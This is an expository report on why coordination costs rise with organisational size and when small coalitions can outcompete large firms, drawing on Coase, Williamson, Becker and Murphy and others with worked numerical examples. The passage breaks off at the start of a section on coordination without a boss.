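# Coordination costs in large organisations and the competitive strength of small coalitions

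## What are coordination costs, and what is being compared?

Coordination costs are the time, money and output lost in making the actions of several people or units fit together. Every organisation has them, in the form of meetings, approvals, waiting and duplicate work, and anyone who has moved from a small employer to a large one has probably noticed the increase. Because size also brings savings, economists have argued since the 1930s about how large a firm can usefully become, and about when several small groups with no common boss can do the same work better. The question also matters for the companies that train the most capable AI models, because each has to carry out safety rules across its own departments, and any rule binding all of them needs an agreement among rivals.

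In *The Windows Shutdown Crapfest*, Moishe Lettvin (2006) recalled spending a full year as a programmer on the menu for switching off the computer in Windows Vista, which Microsoft released in January 2007. He thought the job should have taken a week from design to testing. He guessed that 24 people in three teams worked on the feature. Six layers of management separated each team from a manager they all shared, so 43 people in total had a voice in it. None of the 24 had the final say, according to the extract in *How many Microsofties does it take to implement the Off menu?* (2006), and Lettvin left without learning who did. The teams also worked on separate copies of the code. Changes passed up and down a tree of repositories at intervals, and Lettvin's team was four levels from the root, according to Microsoft's *When your feature hits the blogosphere*.

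In a three-person firm where the menu's designer sits next to the person who writes the underlying code, the same decision takes one conversation. Lettvin's story is one man's memory of a frustrating job, and the three-person firm is imaginary, so the contrast doesn't measure coordination costs, but it does illustrate how coordination can take up a year.

### Willing people can still fail to coordinate

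Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as managing dependencies between activities. If no activity depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. People mostly notice coordination when it breaks down, which can happen even when nobody is lazy or selfish. For example, passengers sit on a runway for hours because the airline cannot find a gate, or a guest with a reservation arrives at a full hotel.

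Coordination problems differ from incentive problems, which concern getting people to want to do their part. Two friends who both want to meet but have not agreed where can each wait all evening at a different station. Camerer and Knez, in *Coordination, Organizational Boundaries and Fads in Business Practices*, use game theory to explain how people's expectations can fail to line up even when nobody has a reason to leave the work to others. Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, trace many such failures to the way people think about organising. People concentrate on dividing up a task and neglect putting the pieces back together. According to *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), Heath and Staudenmayer also say that people underestimate how far one task depends on another and explain too little to specialists in other fields.

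Poor coordination and slack effort are hard to tell apart in data. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) describes a study in which Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had men pull on a rope. One man alone averaged 63 kg of force, three together managed 160 kg and eight managed 248 kg, about half the total of eight separate pulls. The psychologist Steiner later showed that the shortfall grew in exact proportion to the number of links between members, which seemed strong evidence that the men were pulling at different moments or in different directions. Ingham and colleagues then blindfolded people pulling alone and led them to believe that others were pulling with them. Poor coordination was impossible, but they still pulled at only 90% of their solo strength when they imagined one partner, and at 85% when they imagined two to six. Real groups of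 six had reached 78%, so most of the loss came from slack effort rather than the poor coordination that Steiner's result had suggested.

Shouting gave a different mix of lost effort and poor coordination. In the first experiment by Latane and colleagues, groups of six made only 40% of the noise that their members' solo shouts implied. In the second, people wearing headphones shouted alone but believed that five others were shouting too, and their effort fell to 74% of the solo level, according to Psychology Notes HQ's *Social Loafing*. The gap between 74% and 40% would then come from voices that cancel out, point in different directions or peak at different moments. This is a rough inference, since the two experiments differed in more than the headphones. Still, a fall in output per head as a group grows does not by itself measure coordination cost.

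Some economists do not separate the two. In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1994) include shirking and attempts to hold colleagues to ransom under "coordination", along with simple confusion. The narrower meaning is more useful here because the remedies differ. A bonus may stop people shirking, but three teams would still need to know which menu to build.

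### Why one firm does not do everything

A manager is only one way to handle a dependency. Malone and Crowston point out that three workers who need the same machine in a machine shop can take turns, keep to preassigned slots, let a manager choose, or bid money for it. Economists had long said that prices, the last of these methods, coordinate an economy. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can do this. Inside a firm, a worker changes departments because someone orders him to, not because relative prices have changed.

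Coase's answer was that using the market is costly. A buyer must find out the prices, then negotiate and conclude a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces these contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions, within certain limits, in return for pay. This arrangement is most valuable when the buyer needs a service for a long time and cannot yet say exactly what it will involve. Coase called the costs of using the market "marketing costs". They are now usually called transaction costs, a phrase he did not use in the 1937 article (Essential Scholars, 2023). His later list of these costs, quoted in course notes from San José State University, includes finding someone to deal with, bargaining, drawing up a contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it.

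Organising inside a firm saves these costs, but Coase gave several reasons why one giant firm does not produce everything. As a firm grows, each additional transaction may cost more to organise, and the person in charge may get worse at putting people and materials where they are most valuable. Labour or other inputs may also cost a large firm more, for instance because some people would rather run a small business than a department. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

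Suppose firm B spends 100 on organising its work, and buying from B costs firm A another 8 in searching, haggling and checking. A gains by taking B over only if it can organise B's work for less than 108. If A is already so stretched that the job would cost it 115, the two firms stay separate and trade.

Coase expected the cost of organising work inside a firm to rise with distance, the variety of the work and the likelihood of price changes. Better communication can make firms larger or smaller. He listed the telephone among the inventions that tend to make firms larger, but added in a footnote that it also makes buying from outsiders cheaper, so firms shrink if this second effect is stronger.

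A serious objection to this theory is that it comes close to being true by definition, since any firm's size can be attributed to its transaction costs after the fact. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, accepts that the theory began as a tautology. His remedy was to name, before looking at the outcome, the features of a transaction that ought to make dealing at arm's length risky. The main one is equipment that loses its value if the partner walks away. He cites a study of the railways that carried car parts. At first the carriers owned both the oversized wagons and the racks that held the parts in place. Any car maker could use the wagons, but each rack was useful to only one of them. Disputes arose over the racks, and the shippers came to own most of them. The theory could have been wrong about this pattern, so the example is more informative than the general statement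 that transaction costs determine a firm's size.

### What size buys, and which tasks come apart

Economies of scale are a fall in cost per unit as output grows. A baker who has heated an oven for ten loaves can bake forty for little extra fuel, so each loaf costs less. Diseconomies of scale are a rise in cost per unit, and coordination is one source of them. Both can be at work in the same company. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, analysed 784 large American manufacturers and found evidence of each, with effects on performance that tend to cancel out. A flat relation between size and profit can therefore hide two large forces. (His sample held only large firms, so it cannot say how small ones or groups of them would have fared.)

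Specialisation is a different benefit, and it isn't limited to large firms. Becker and Murphy call any group that makes something by dividing up the tasks a "team", whether or not its members share an employer. A company that supplies doors to General Motors is on the team that builds the car. Only the savings that separate firms could not get by trading with each other count as the large firm's scale advantage.

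How well separate firms can coordinate depends on the task. An interface is the set of rules for how parts connect. For example, the shape of a plug and the voltage behind the socket are standard, so a lamp maker doesn't have to consult the power company. A task is modular if people can do its parts separately because they settled the interface in advance. A shared dinner is modular once the guests have agreed who brings which course. Designing a car is not, at least at the start. P2P Foundation's *Coordination Theory* gives the example of one engineer working on the engine and another on the body, which both have to fit the same vehicle. Once the engineers have fixed the mounting points and the space under the bonnet, they can mostly work separately, even though the parts still depend on each other as much as before. *Organization design*, a 2012 article, makes the general claim that people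 can be interdependent without needing to pass information between them.

People have some choice over how they divide work between specialists. Becker and Murphy imagine historians who each specialise in only a few years. They would know those years very well but would have to consult each other constantly, since events in one year affect the next. If each historian covered a longer and more self-contained period, they would have somewhat less expertise but need much less consultation.

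### Three forms and one inequality

This report compares three ways of organising the same work: a large firm, a small firm and a coalition. The large firm employs everyone involved, and someone at the top can settle any dispute by giving an order. The small firm also has a boss, but few people and little equipment. A coalition consists of separate organisations or individuals that pursue a shared aim without a common boss. Some coalitions, such as groups of suppliers, rely on detailed contracts, while others rely on little more than a common standard and goodwill. Williamson's early work recognised only firms and markets, but he later added hybrid contracts between the two, a category that includes many coalitions.

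Take a fixed output and add up what it costs. Let *L* be the large firm's internal coordination cost, including what it loses as instructions pass down through layers of managers. Let *M* be the internal coordination costs of all the coalition's members together. *S* is the scale advantage, the amount by which production itself is cheaper in the large firm. *D* is what the coalition spends on dealing across its boundaries, including precautions against members who enjoy the benefit and leave others to pay. If production costs the large firm *P*, its total is *P + L*, and the coalition's total is *P + S + M + D*. The coalition is cheaper only if

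*L − M > S + D*

In words, the large firm's extra internal coordination cost has to exceed its scale advantage (*S*) plus the coalition's cost of dealing across boundaries (*D*). Coase's rule for firms A and B is the same condition with *S* set to zero. For a single small firm, *D* drops out, but *S* is usually larger, and there are some jobs the firm can't do at all.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the large firm spends 30 on internal coordination and the coalition's members spend 8 between them, while the scale advantage is 12 and boundary dealings cost 6. The coalition saves 22 on internal coordination and loses 18 to scale and boundary dealings, so it wins. If the members have not settled their interfaces and boundary dealings cost 12, the coalition loses by 2, although nothing inside the large firm has changed. Stories about bureaucratic waste, even true ones, therefore cannot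 decide the question, because they describe only *L*.

*The other side of the shutdown button* quotes a commentator who found it unsurprising that so many people had a say in the Vista menu, since it was going onto hundreds of millions of computers. The post agrees that the menu was highly visible, and adds that it had ties to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The size of that market is a scale advantage, because the cost of one menu is spread over every copy sold. But the ties to the kernel meant that the task was not modular, so three separate companies building the same menu would have needed many of the same conversations, and contracts as well.

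The inequality also shares the weakness of Coase's argument. If someone infers *L* from the fact that a firm lost, no outcome could show that the inequality is wrong. It can be tested only when its terms are measured independently, or when a visible feature of the task, such as a fixed interface, predicts the winner beforehand.

### Four things "outperform" can mean

People who say that small groups outperform large ones may be comparing cost for a given output, output per person, total output, speed or novelty. Whether small or large groups do better can depend on the measure.

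Output per person and total output can favour groups of different sizes. In Ringelmann's rope-pulling experiment, three men pulled about 53 kg each and eight pulled 31 kg each, but only the eight could move a load that needs 200 kg of pull. In Becker and Murphy's model, each member of a team of *n* people produces *y = B(n) − C(n)*, where *B* is the gain from specialising and *C* is the coordination cost per member. Output per person peaks at the size where one more member adds as much to *C* as to *B*. Total output, *n* times *y*, is still rising at that size, because a new member adds almost a full share and hardly lowers anyone else's output. An organisation that maximises total output will therefore grow past the size that is best per person, and it will look inefficient next to a smaller rival while producing more.

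Comparing speed requires stating the inequality in days instead of money. The two versions can give different results, since a coalition with a low wage bill may still wait months for its slowest member to agree, and a large firm can sometimes finish sooner by paying more people to work on a problem.

Novelty, meaning new ideas or products rather than more of the existing ones, is the hardest to include in the comparison because it has no obvious unit. It may even turn a cost into a benefit. Two groups that unknowingly work on the same problem waste money if the solution is routine, but the second attempt may be worth paying for if nobody knows which design will work.

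## Why does coordination cost more as an organisation grows?

A larger company will spend more on coordination in total, but size becomes a disadvantage only if the cost per person, or per unit of output, also rises. Economists and engineers have proposed several reasons why it might. Some of these costs rise steeply as a small group grows but level off once the group reorganises, so the effect of size depends on which costs a large firm faces.

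### The number of conversations

The simplest explanation is that the number of pairs of people who can talk to each other grows faster than the number of people. In a group of *n* people, each person can talk to *n* − 1 others, which makes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten people make 45 pairs and fifteen make 105, so increasing the group by half more than doubles the number of pairs. The 24 people who worked on the Vista shutdown menu made 276 pairs, and the 43 who had a voice in it made 903.

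This arithmetic is part of the case for Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers also need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. The law is about late projects, which have little time left to make up for those lost hours. It doesn't imply that a team that was larger from the start would have been slower.

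Lera and Sornette (2019), in *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations*, weigh the gains from working together against a coordination cost that grows with the number of pairs. In their starting formula, a group of *N* people produces *μN^β − λN²*, where *μ* measures productivity and *λ* the cost of coordination. If *β* is below 2, output rises to a peak and then falls as the group grows. With *β* = 1.5, a value they draw from research on open-source software, doubling productivity relative to coordination cost quadruples the group size at which output peaks. They speculate that digital networks and artificial intelligence might have this effect. Taken literally, the formula implies that very large groups produce less than small ones. They call this counterfactual, because the output of large firms and countries grows roughly in proportion to the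 number of people in them.

Counting every possible pair overstates the cost of coordination because people in a large organisation do not all deal with each other. If everyone in an organisation of 1,000 dealt with everyone else, there would be 499,500 pairs. Suppose instead that they are divided into 100 groups of ten, and one representative of each group deals with the other 99. The groups contain 45 pairs each, or 4,500 in all, and the representatives make another 4,950. The total is 9,450, about 2% of the original number. In general, with the best division into a single tier of groups, the number of pairs grows roughly as *N*^(4/3) instead of *N*².

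Adding more tiers reduces the number of pairs further. If the 100 representatives form ten groups of ten, and each of these groups sends one person to a top group, the total falls to 4,995 pairs, or about five per person. The figure is still about five per person with a million people, if the firm keeps adding tiers in the same way. Lera and Sornette show that the total cost then grows roughly in proportion to *N*, apart from some logarithmic terms. The pair count explains why a large organisation needs a structure, but not why coordination would cost more per person in an organisation that has one.

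A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but messages have to travel further. In the three-tier example, a message between two people in distant groups may need five handovers instead of the one needed for a direct conversation, and each handover takes time. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* models a firm that minimises the sum of its managers' wages and its losses from slow decisions. In this model, the best span of control (the number of subordinates one manager directs) generally gets wider towards the bottom of the firm. If only delay matters, the best span is the same at every level.

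Grouping also works only if the people who most need to talk are in the same group. If every group's work depends on every other's, each group's sole representative becomes a bottleneck, or people bypass the representative and talk in pairs again. A fixed interface removes the need for many of these conversations, whereas a messaging system only makes each one easier.

Abolishing bosses would not remove the problem either. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, give the example of a law partnership, whose members benefit from each other only if they know who has which expertise and who has time to spare. Everybody knows this in a small partnership, but in a large one a partner must first find out whom to ask, and the members come to rely on someone who collects and passes on this information. That person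 may be a secretary with no authority over anyone, and a searchable staff directory does part of the same job.

### What gets lost between layers

Long communication routes do more damage if messages change on the way. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass stories and pictures along a chain, each working from the previous person's version. A line drawing of an owl turned into a recognisable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it. Bartlett noted that people were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important.

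Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, based a theory of firm size on control loss, the share of a superior's intentions that is lost as orders pass down through several managers and facts about the work pass back up. The top manager's attention is also limited. When the firm expands, she can learn about the new units only by knowing less about the old ones, so her instructions to each become less detailed. Williamson argued that control loss would occur even if every subordinate fully shared her aims.

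His model, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn restate, needs few assumptions. The firm has *n* levels, including the top manager. Each manager directs *s* people, so there are *s*^(*n*−1) operatives at the bottom, and only they produce anything. A fraction *a* of a superior's intentions survives each step down. After *n* − 1 steps a fraction *a*^(*n*−1) is left, and useful output is (*as*)^(*n*−1). Operatives earn *w*, and every manager earns *b* times as much as the people directly below. Adding up the levels gives a wage bill of almost exactly *ws*^*n*/(*s* − *b*). If *p* is the price of a unit after paying for materials, the firm's profit is

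*p*(*as*)^(*n*−1) − *ws*^*n*/(*s* − *b*)

Suppose each manager directs ten people, operatives earn 1, each level earns 1.5 times as much as the level below, and *p* is 2. If 90% of intentions survive each layer (*a* = 0.90), the figures are as follows.

| Layers below the top | Operatives | Share of intentions that survives | Revenue after materials | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90% | 18 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
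| 2 | 100 | 81% | 162 | 117 | 45 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 73% | 1,458 | 1,176 | 282 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 66% | 13,122 | 11,764 | 1,358 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 59% | 118,098 | 117,646 | 452 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 53% | 1,062,882 | 1,176,469 | −113,587 |

Profit peaks at four layers below the top, with 10,000 operatives, and turns negative at six. Growth is limited by revenue per operative, which falls from 1.80 with one layer to 1.06 with six. Managers' salaries are not the limit, because they add at most 0.18 to the cost of each operative, however many layers there are. The firm breaks even when about 59% of the top manager's intentions reach the bottom.

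If 95% survives each layer instead, the peak moves to ten layers, which would mean ten billion operatives, more than the world's population. Halving the loss per layer roughly doubles the number of layers at the peak, and every extra layer multiplies the workforce by ten. Mistaking an *a* of 0.95 for 0.90 would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether control loss limits the firm at all. To explain an actual firm's size this way, one would have to measure *a* to within a few percentage points, or show that it falls as the firm grows.

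By the model's figures in the table, ten separate firms with 1,000 operatives each would together earn about 2,820, roughly twice as much as one firm with 10,000. They could lose about 1,460 to dealings across firm boundaries and reduced scale advantage before the single firm did better. But by the same arithmetic, 10,000 people each working alone would earn a total profit of 10,000, so nobody would form a firm. Williamson assumed that the firm had already exhausted the gains from specialisation, so the comparison is fair only between firms large enough to have those gains.

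### Can supervision remove the limit?

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, objected that the limit on a firm's size depends on how supervision works. In their model, the firm monitors employees to keep them from idling. The number of layers may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when someone is monitoring them, but it does not if they can't tell.

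Suppose a job takes effort that an employee values at 1, and anyone the supervisor catches idling loses the wage. A supervisor with five subordinates has a one-in-five chance of checking each of them. A wage of 5 is then just enough to keep them working, since idling saves 1 but carries a one-in-five chance of losing 5. The supervisor faces the same incentive under her own boss, so with high enough wages everyone at every level works fully, and nothing is lost from one layer to the next. But if employees know when the check is coming, they can work while the boss looks and rest afterwards. A supervisor who does this will check her subordinates less, and the losses can build up down the chain.

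A simplified version of the model shows how much the results depend on the details. If a worker's output is worth more than four times the cost of effort, each additional layer raises profit and the best firm is infinitely large. Below that value, no layer is worth adding and everyone should work alone. Real firms fit neither result. The simplified model also gives managers near the top the widest spans of control, which is the opposite of the result in the model based on delay.

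Camacho and White (1981) replied to Calvo and Wellisz in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm*. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn consider the reply a mathematical refutation, though they say so in a footnote without going through the steps. A simpler, non-mathematical objection is that unannounced checks can stop people from idling but cannot stop an honest subordinate from misunderstanding an instruction, which Williamson also counts as control loss. Calvo and Wellisz therefore showed only that one source of control loss need not limit a firm's size.

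In later models, the firm chooses more of its own structure. Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches in a model that determines effort, pay, spans and the number of layers. Effort and pay are lower further down the hierarchy, and workers exert less effort if the firm expands without better technology. This makes it harder to treat *a* as a constant as a firm grows. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, derive a limit on the firm's size without assuming garbled messages or a fixed *a*. Managers know more than the owner about what the firm can do, and they can use this knowledge to gain extra income. The owner recovers some of this income by paying them less than the full value of what they add, which makes the firm less efficient. The inefficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy, and the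 cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make a much stronger claim, that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a boss and a subordinate who are both honest but sometimes misunderstand each other. Bad information leads the boss to ask worse questions, which bring back worse information. Control suddenly collapsed in eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, and it also collapsed in the other two when the runs were longer. However, control did not collapse in an earlier version, in which the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of questions. It collapsed only after they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2. They justify the change with experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them. Those experiments support a curve of some kind, but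 they don't establish that real firms follow one that leads to collapse.

A firm can reduce control loss by letting information skip layers. A chief executive who writes to all staff directly sends everyone the same words, and one who visits a factory sees it directly rather than through three managers' summaries. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn are sceptical that monitoring can do much. They reject a model by the economists Marris and Mueller, in which monitoring lets firms grow without limit, arguing that a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. This seems to overlook that a manager can correct an error passed on by several people if she compares the finished work with her original instruction. Control loss is harder to reduce when information travels up. Email lets 10,000 people write to the chief executive, but she cannot read it all, so someone has to summarise it. Delegation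 avoids part of this problem, because managers need less information about decisions they leave to the people on the spot.

### Specialists who depend on each other

In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires many tasks, all essential, which a team of *n* people divides equally. Members of a larger team have fewer tasks each and can spend more time on each one, so they have more reason to become good at it. Without coordination costs, the best team would therefore include everyone in the market. This matches Adam Smith's view that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. Becker and Murphy think the cost of combining specialists usually limits it much sooner.

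Lowering the cost of coordination does not necessarily reduce how much people spend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each member of a team of *n* people produces 10√*n* and spends *n* on coordination. Members keep the most in a team of 25, where each produces 50, spends 25 on coordination and keeps 25. If better software halves the cost of coordination to *n*/2, the best team size rises to 100. Each member then produces 100 and keeps 50, but spends 50 on coordination, twice as much as before. Other curves would give other figures, but a large number of meetings can be worthwhile if they make useful specialisation possible.

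Like lower coordination costs, more knowledge encourages people to specialise, because it raises the return to doing so. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15% of doctors in the nineteenth century were specialists, while over 75% of American doctors were by the time they wrote. Coordination costs still limit how narrowly doctors specialise. Most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. There are narrower specialists for liver disease and cancer, where the knowledge needed is extensive. The paediatricians are better evidence for the theory than the long-run rise in specialists, which would also fit Smith's explanation because markets grew over the same period.

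This mechanism limits how finely people divide their work, but that does not necessarily limit the size of a firm. A team in Becker and Murphy's sense can run across several employers, and many of the things that reduce coordination costs also work between employers, including the trust, court-enforced contracts and short distances they mention. The small-arms makers of nineteenth-century Birmingham, for instance, crowded into a small part of the city, much as computer companies later did in Silicon Valley. When neighbours can supply a part reliably, a company has less reason to make it. A general fall in coordination costs can therefore reduce *D* as well as *L*, as Coase noted of the telephone.

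Broader training also reduces the need for coordination. A lawyer with an economics degree needs fewer conversations with economists. Becker and Murphy observe that people combine economics with law more often than with medicine, as one would expect, since a medical degree takes much longer.

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled how a firm should arrange knowledge if experts are expensive and questions take time. In his model, workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to managers, who solve most of those and pass only the hardest ones further up. A customer-service department works in roughly this way, as staff follow a script for the usual complaints and a supervisor handles the unusual ones.

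Suppose a worker meets twenty problems a week, solves eighteen and takes the other two to a manager, who spends half an hour on each. A manager with a 40-hour week can then support 40 workers. If she solves nine in ten of the 80 problems they bring her, she passes on eight a week. A senior manager who also spends half an hour on each can support ten managers, and so 400 workers. The first layer of help takes one hour per worker per week, the next takes six minutes and, at the same rates, the one above that takes less than a minute. The total stays below 67 minutes however many layers the firm adds. As with the pair count, a well-designed hierarchy keeps coordination time per worker nearly constant.

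An organisation's hierarchy stays flat only while most problems are familiar. If a new product or regulation means that workers can solve just half of their problems, they pass ten a week to their manager instead of two, so a manager can support only eight workers instead of 40. Large organisations that run smoothly in normal times may therefore develop backlogs when conditions change, even if everyone is as hard-working and competent as before.

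Technology that lets one manager support more workers can either leave more decisions with the workers or shift them to managers. If a searchable manual lets workers solve 19 of every 20 problems instead of 18, they ask half as many questions, so one manager can support twice as many workers, and the workers make more decisions themselves. A messaging system that cuts the time a manager spends on each question from 30 minutes to 15 also doubles the number of workers the manager can support. But it makes asking easier relative to learning, so workers learn less and managers make more of the decisions.

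### Lobbying inside the firm

Everyone in these models is trying to get the work done, except in those about idleness and private information. People in a firm also want promotions, budgets and interesting projects, and they spend time persuading whoever hands these out. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts analysed the resulting "influence costs" in their chapter for Alt and Shepsle's *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (1990). They defined these as the losses caused when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their private benefit. The losses include those from bad decisions when the lobbying succeeds and those from the organisation's efforts to control lobbying.

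When a head office has to choose which of two divisions will get a new laboratory, each division might assign three good engineers to prepare its case for a month. The firm then loses six engineer-months of work even if the better division wins. If the worse one wins because it had better slides, the firm has also put the laboratory in the wrong place. And if head office responds by requiring a forty-page standard form for all future requests, every division will have to spend time filling it in.

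Milgrom and Roberts argue that influence costs come with having a boss who can settle disputes, because employees have reason to lobby anyone with that discretion. These costs can arise without physical assets, so the argument also applies to software developers, consultancies and law firms, whose only significant assets are the working relationships among their employees. Ownership-based theories of the firm explain little about such firms because they focus on who controls physical assets.

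These costs do not by definition rise with size, however. Two partners can waste half their week lobbying each other. Size may matter because it increases the number of rivals. In a simple model of contests by the economist Gordon Tullock, each contestant's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, and *n* equal rivals together spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value. Two rivals for a budget of 100 waste 50, ten waste 90 and a hundred waste 99, so most of the increase comes with the first ten rivals. The cost per head would keep rising only if a bigger firm had bigger prizes per employee or more decisions that people could influence. Large firms may well have both, because a central office that controls many units has more to give away, but this is an empirical question.

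The usual remedy is to make decisions harder to influence. A firm can set pay by grade and length of service, divide the budget by formula, or refuse to reopen past decisions. Such rules can stop a manager from rewarding an excellent employee, but Powell (2013), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Organizational Practices and Firm Boundaries*, follows Milgrom and Roberts in arguing that they can still be the best available response. He adds that complex decisions may be easier to influence. If so, firms with more complex decisions would choose more rigid practices, and some of what looks like bad management would be a sensible response to a difficult position. This could partly explain why researchers find that badly managed firms also perform worse.

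Better measurement can help too, since a division that reports its results in figures anyone can check has less room to exaggerate. But people then argue about which figures count, which also uses up the firm's resources. Powell also finds that influence activities can affect where a firm draws its boundaries. Turning a division into a separate company ends its claim on head office's budget, although it may still lobby its former parent as a supplier. Under a less drastic policy, selective intervention, head office would leave the division alone except where central direction would improve the result, but every division manager would then have a reason to argue that his case was an exception.

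## Why can a large firm not run itself as many small ones?

Control loss and overload limit a firm's size only if its top managers try to direct everything. They could instead practise selective intervention, leaving most decisions to the units. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, used this possibility to criticise earlier explanations of why firms stop growing, including his own. Suppose two firms merge and the new head office intervenes only where this brings a gain, for instance by managing their cash together. The merged firm would never do worse than the two did apart, and would sometimes do better. The same argument favours each further merger, until one firm runs everything. In the terms of the inequality, such a firm would reduce *L* to *M* while keeping its scale advantage and avoiding *D*, so no coalition could beat it.

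### Why head office cannot keep its promise

Williamson looked for the flaw by imagining a manufacturer that buys a supplier from its owner-manager. To preserve his incentives, the two agree that he will stay on as manager and keep the supplier's profit. A formula sets the price the manufacturer pays for parts. The manager runs the supplier as before, except that he must obey if the manufacturer orders a change.

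This arrangement gives the former owner a reason to neglect the machines, which now belong to the parent company. He can raise this year's profit by running them hard and skipping maintenance, so the parent has to pay for inspections that were unnecessary when he owned them. Some New England manufacturers had this problem around 1900. They provided floor space, machinery and materials to contractors inside their factories, who hired their own workers and earned a negotiated price per piece. The contractors took poor care of the equipment and regularly delayed introducing better production methods until they had settled the terms of their next contract.

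The parent can also cheat. It controls the accounts, so it can lower the price of the parts or charge the unit for more overheads. An independent supplier could respond by taking his machines elsewhere, but the manager no longer owns any. A job guarantee gives him little protection, since the parent can move him to a different job. Williamson noted in 1988 that General Motors bought the computer-services company EDS and made an unusual effort to keep its incentives strong, which led to a long series of disputes, partly about the prices GM proposed to pay.

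Innovation suffers most, because a manager can't count on keeping what an improvement saves. A manager who could save 100 through effort he values at 40 will do so if he expects to keep the savings. But once he has succeeded, the parent can claim that its own staff suggested the idea and take 70, leaving him 30 for effort worth 40. If he foresees this, he does nothing, and the firm as a whole is 60 worse off. The parent would do better to promise him 50 and keep the promise, but once the savings exist, it always gains by taking more. Williamson quotes the economist Branko Horvat's account of a socialist firm whose council promised the staff of a loss-making computer centre a share of any improvement. When a new manager produced a spectacular one, the council declared the scheme inapplicable and divided up the money as it saw fit, and the centre went back to making losses.

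The need to treat employees fairly can have the same effect, even when top managers are not greedy. In late 1980 Tenneco, an American conglomerate with almost 100,000 employees, bought the oil explorer Houston Oil and Minerals, which had 1,200. Tenneco agreed to keep Houston intact as an independent subsidiary and offered its specialists special pay. However, a Tenneco vice president said that Tenneco had to apply the same pay standard to everyone. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34% of its managers and 25% of its exploration staff, many of them to small producers that offered them a share in any oil they found.

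A written rule against head office interfering in its divisions doesn't solve the problem, because the rule needs exceptions. Williamson compares head office to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. If the rule allows interference in an emergency, head office can always claim there is one, and the divisions can't tell whether the claim is true. Two separate companies could take such a dispute to court, but courts mostly stay out of disputes between a firm and its own divisions. Lobbying for exceptions also adds influence costs.

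Williamson acknowledged a gap in this explanation. Salaried managers already run many firms for scattered shareholders, so a merger between two such firms takes away no owner's incentive. He argued that these mergers still do harm, because they make careers and decisions more political. A manager who hopes for a job at head office may do better by conciliating than by bargaining hard. A firm can drop an outside supplier at the first failure, but colleagues who fail expect an inquiry and a second chance. Managers also return each other's favours, and they may replace a struggling unit's machines one at a time without asking whether the unit should exist. Williamson called his examples "merely suggestive" and considered the effects on pay and promotion more speculative, and probably weaker, than those of lost ownership.

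Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*, calls the idea one of the most difficult in the theory of the firm. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, notes that not all economists accept it and that they understand it in different ways. Klein prefers Ludwig von Mises's argument that a firm making everything itself has no market prices to show whether its units use resources well.

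Some evidence also suggests that frequent intervention can help. *More on Selective Intervention*, a post by one of the researchers involved, describes surveys of 528 units in a European financial-services company. Units carried out head office's strategy better in departments where staff saw head office intervene often. The researchers suggest that people find regular intervention predictable and take it as guidance, while rare intervention leaves them uncertain. But carrying out head office's strategy is different from making a profit or inventing something, and Williamson's argument is mainly about effort and ideas from lower in the firm.

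### Divisions with a general office

The best-known attempt to combine independence with central control is the multidivisional firm, which the historian Alfred Chandler described in *Strategy and Structure* (1962). Large American companies had usually grouped people into departments by function, such as manufacturing or sales. Only top executives could settle questions that involved several departments, and as the business became more varied, they spent their time on daily operations. In the 1920s, Du Pont and General Motors instead created divisions for particular products, brands or regions, each with its own functional departments and profit figure. A general office with its own staff monitored the divisions, planned for the long term and decided which divisions would get money to invest.

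Chandler thought this worked because it freed top executives from routine business and made them less likely to favour one part of the firm. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, compares the general office to a miniature capital market, since it moves cash to the divisions that can earn the most with it. This distinguishes it from a holding company, which owns several businesses but has few staff to assess them.

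Separate profit figures make a division's performance more visible, and a busy general office has less time to meddle. But division managers still don't own their divisions, and the office that promises to leave them alone also controls their budgets and promotions. The multidivisional form is therefore better at reducing overload than at preventing broken promises. It also works best for divisions that have little to do with each other, because if the work of two divisions has to match, someone has to decide how.

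### Can units match each other without a boss?

Suppose a company sells a product in America and Japan. Each division wants a design that suits local buyers, but the company saves money if the two designs are similar. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008) show in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* that head office should not always choose the designs, even when similarity matters a lot.

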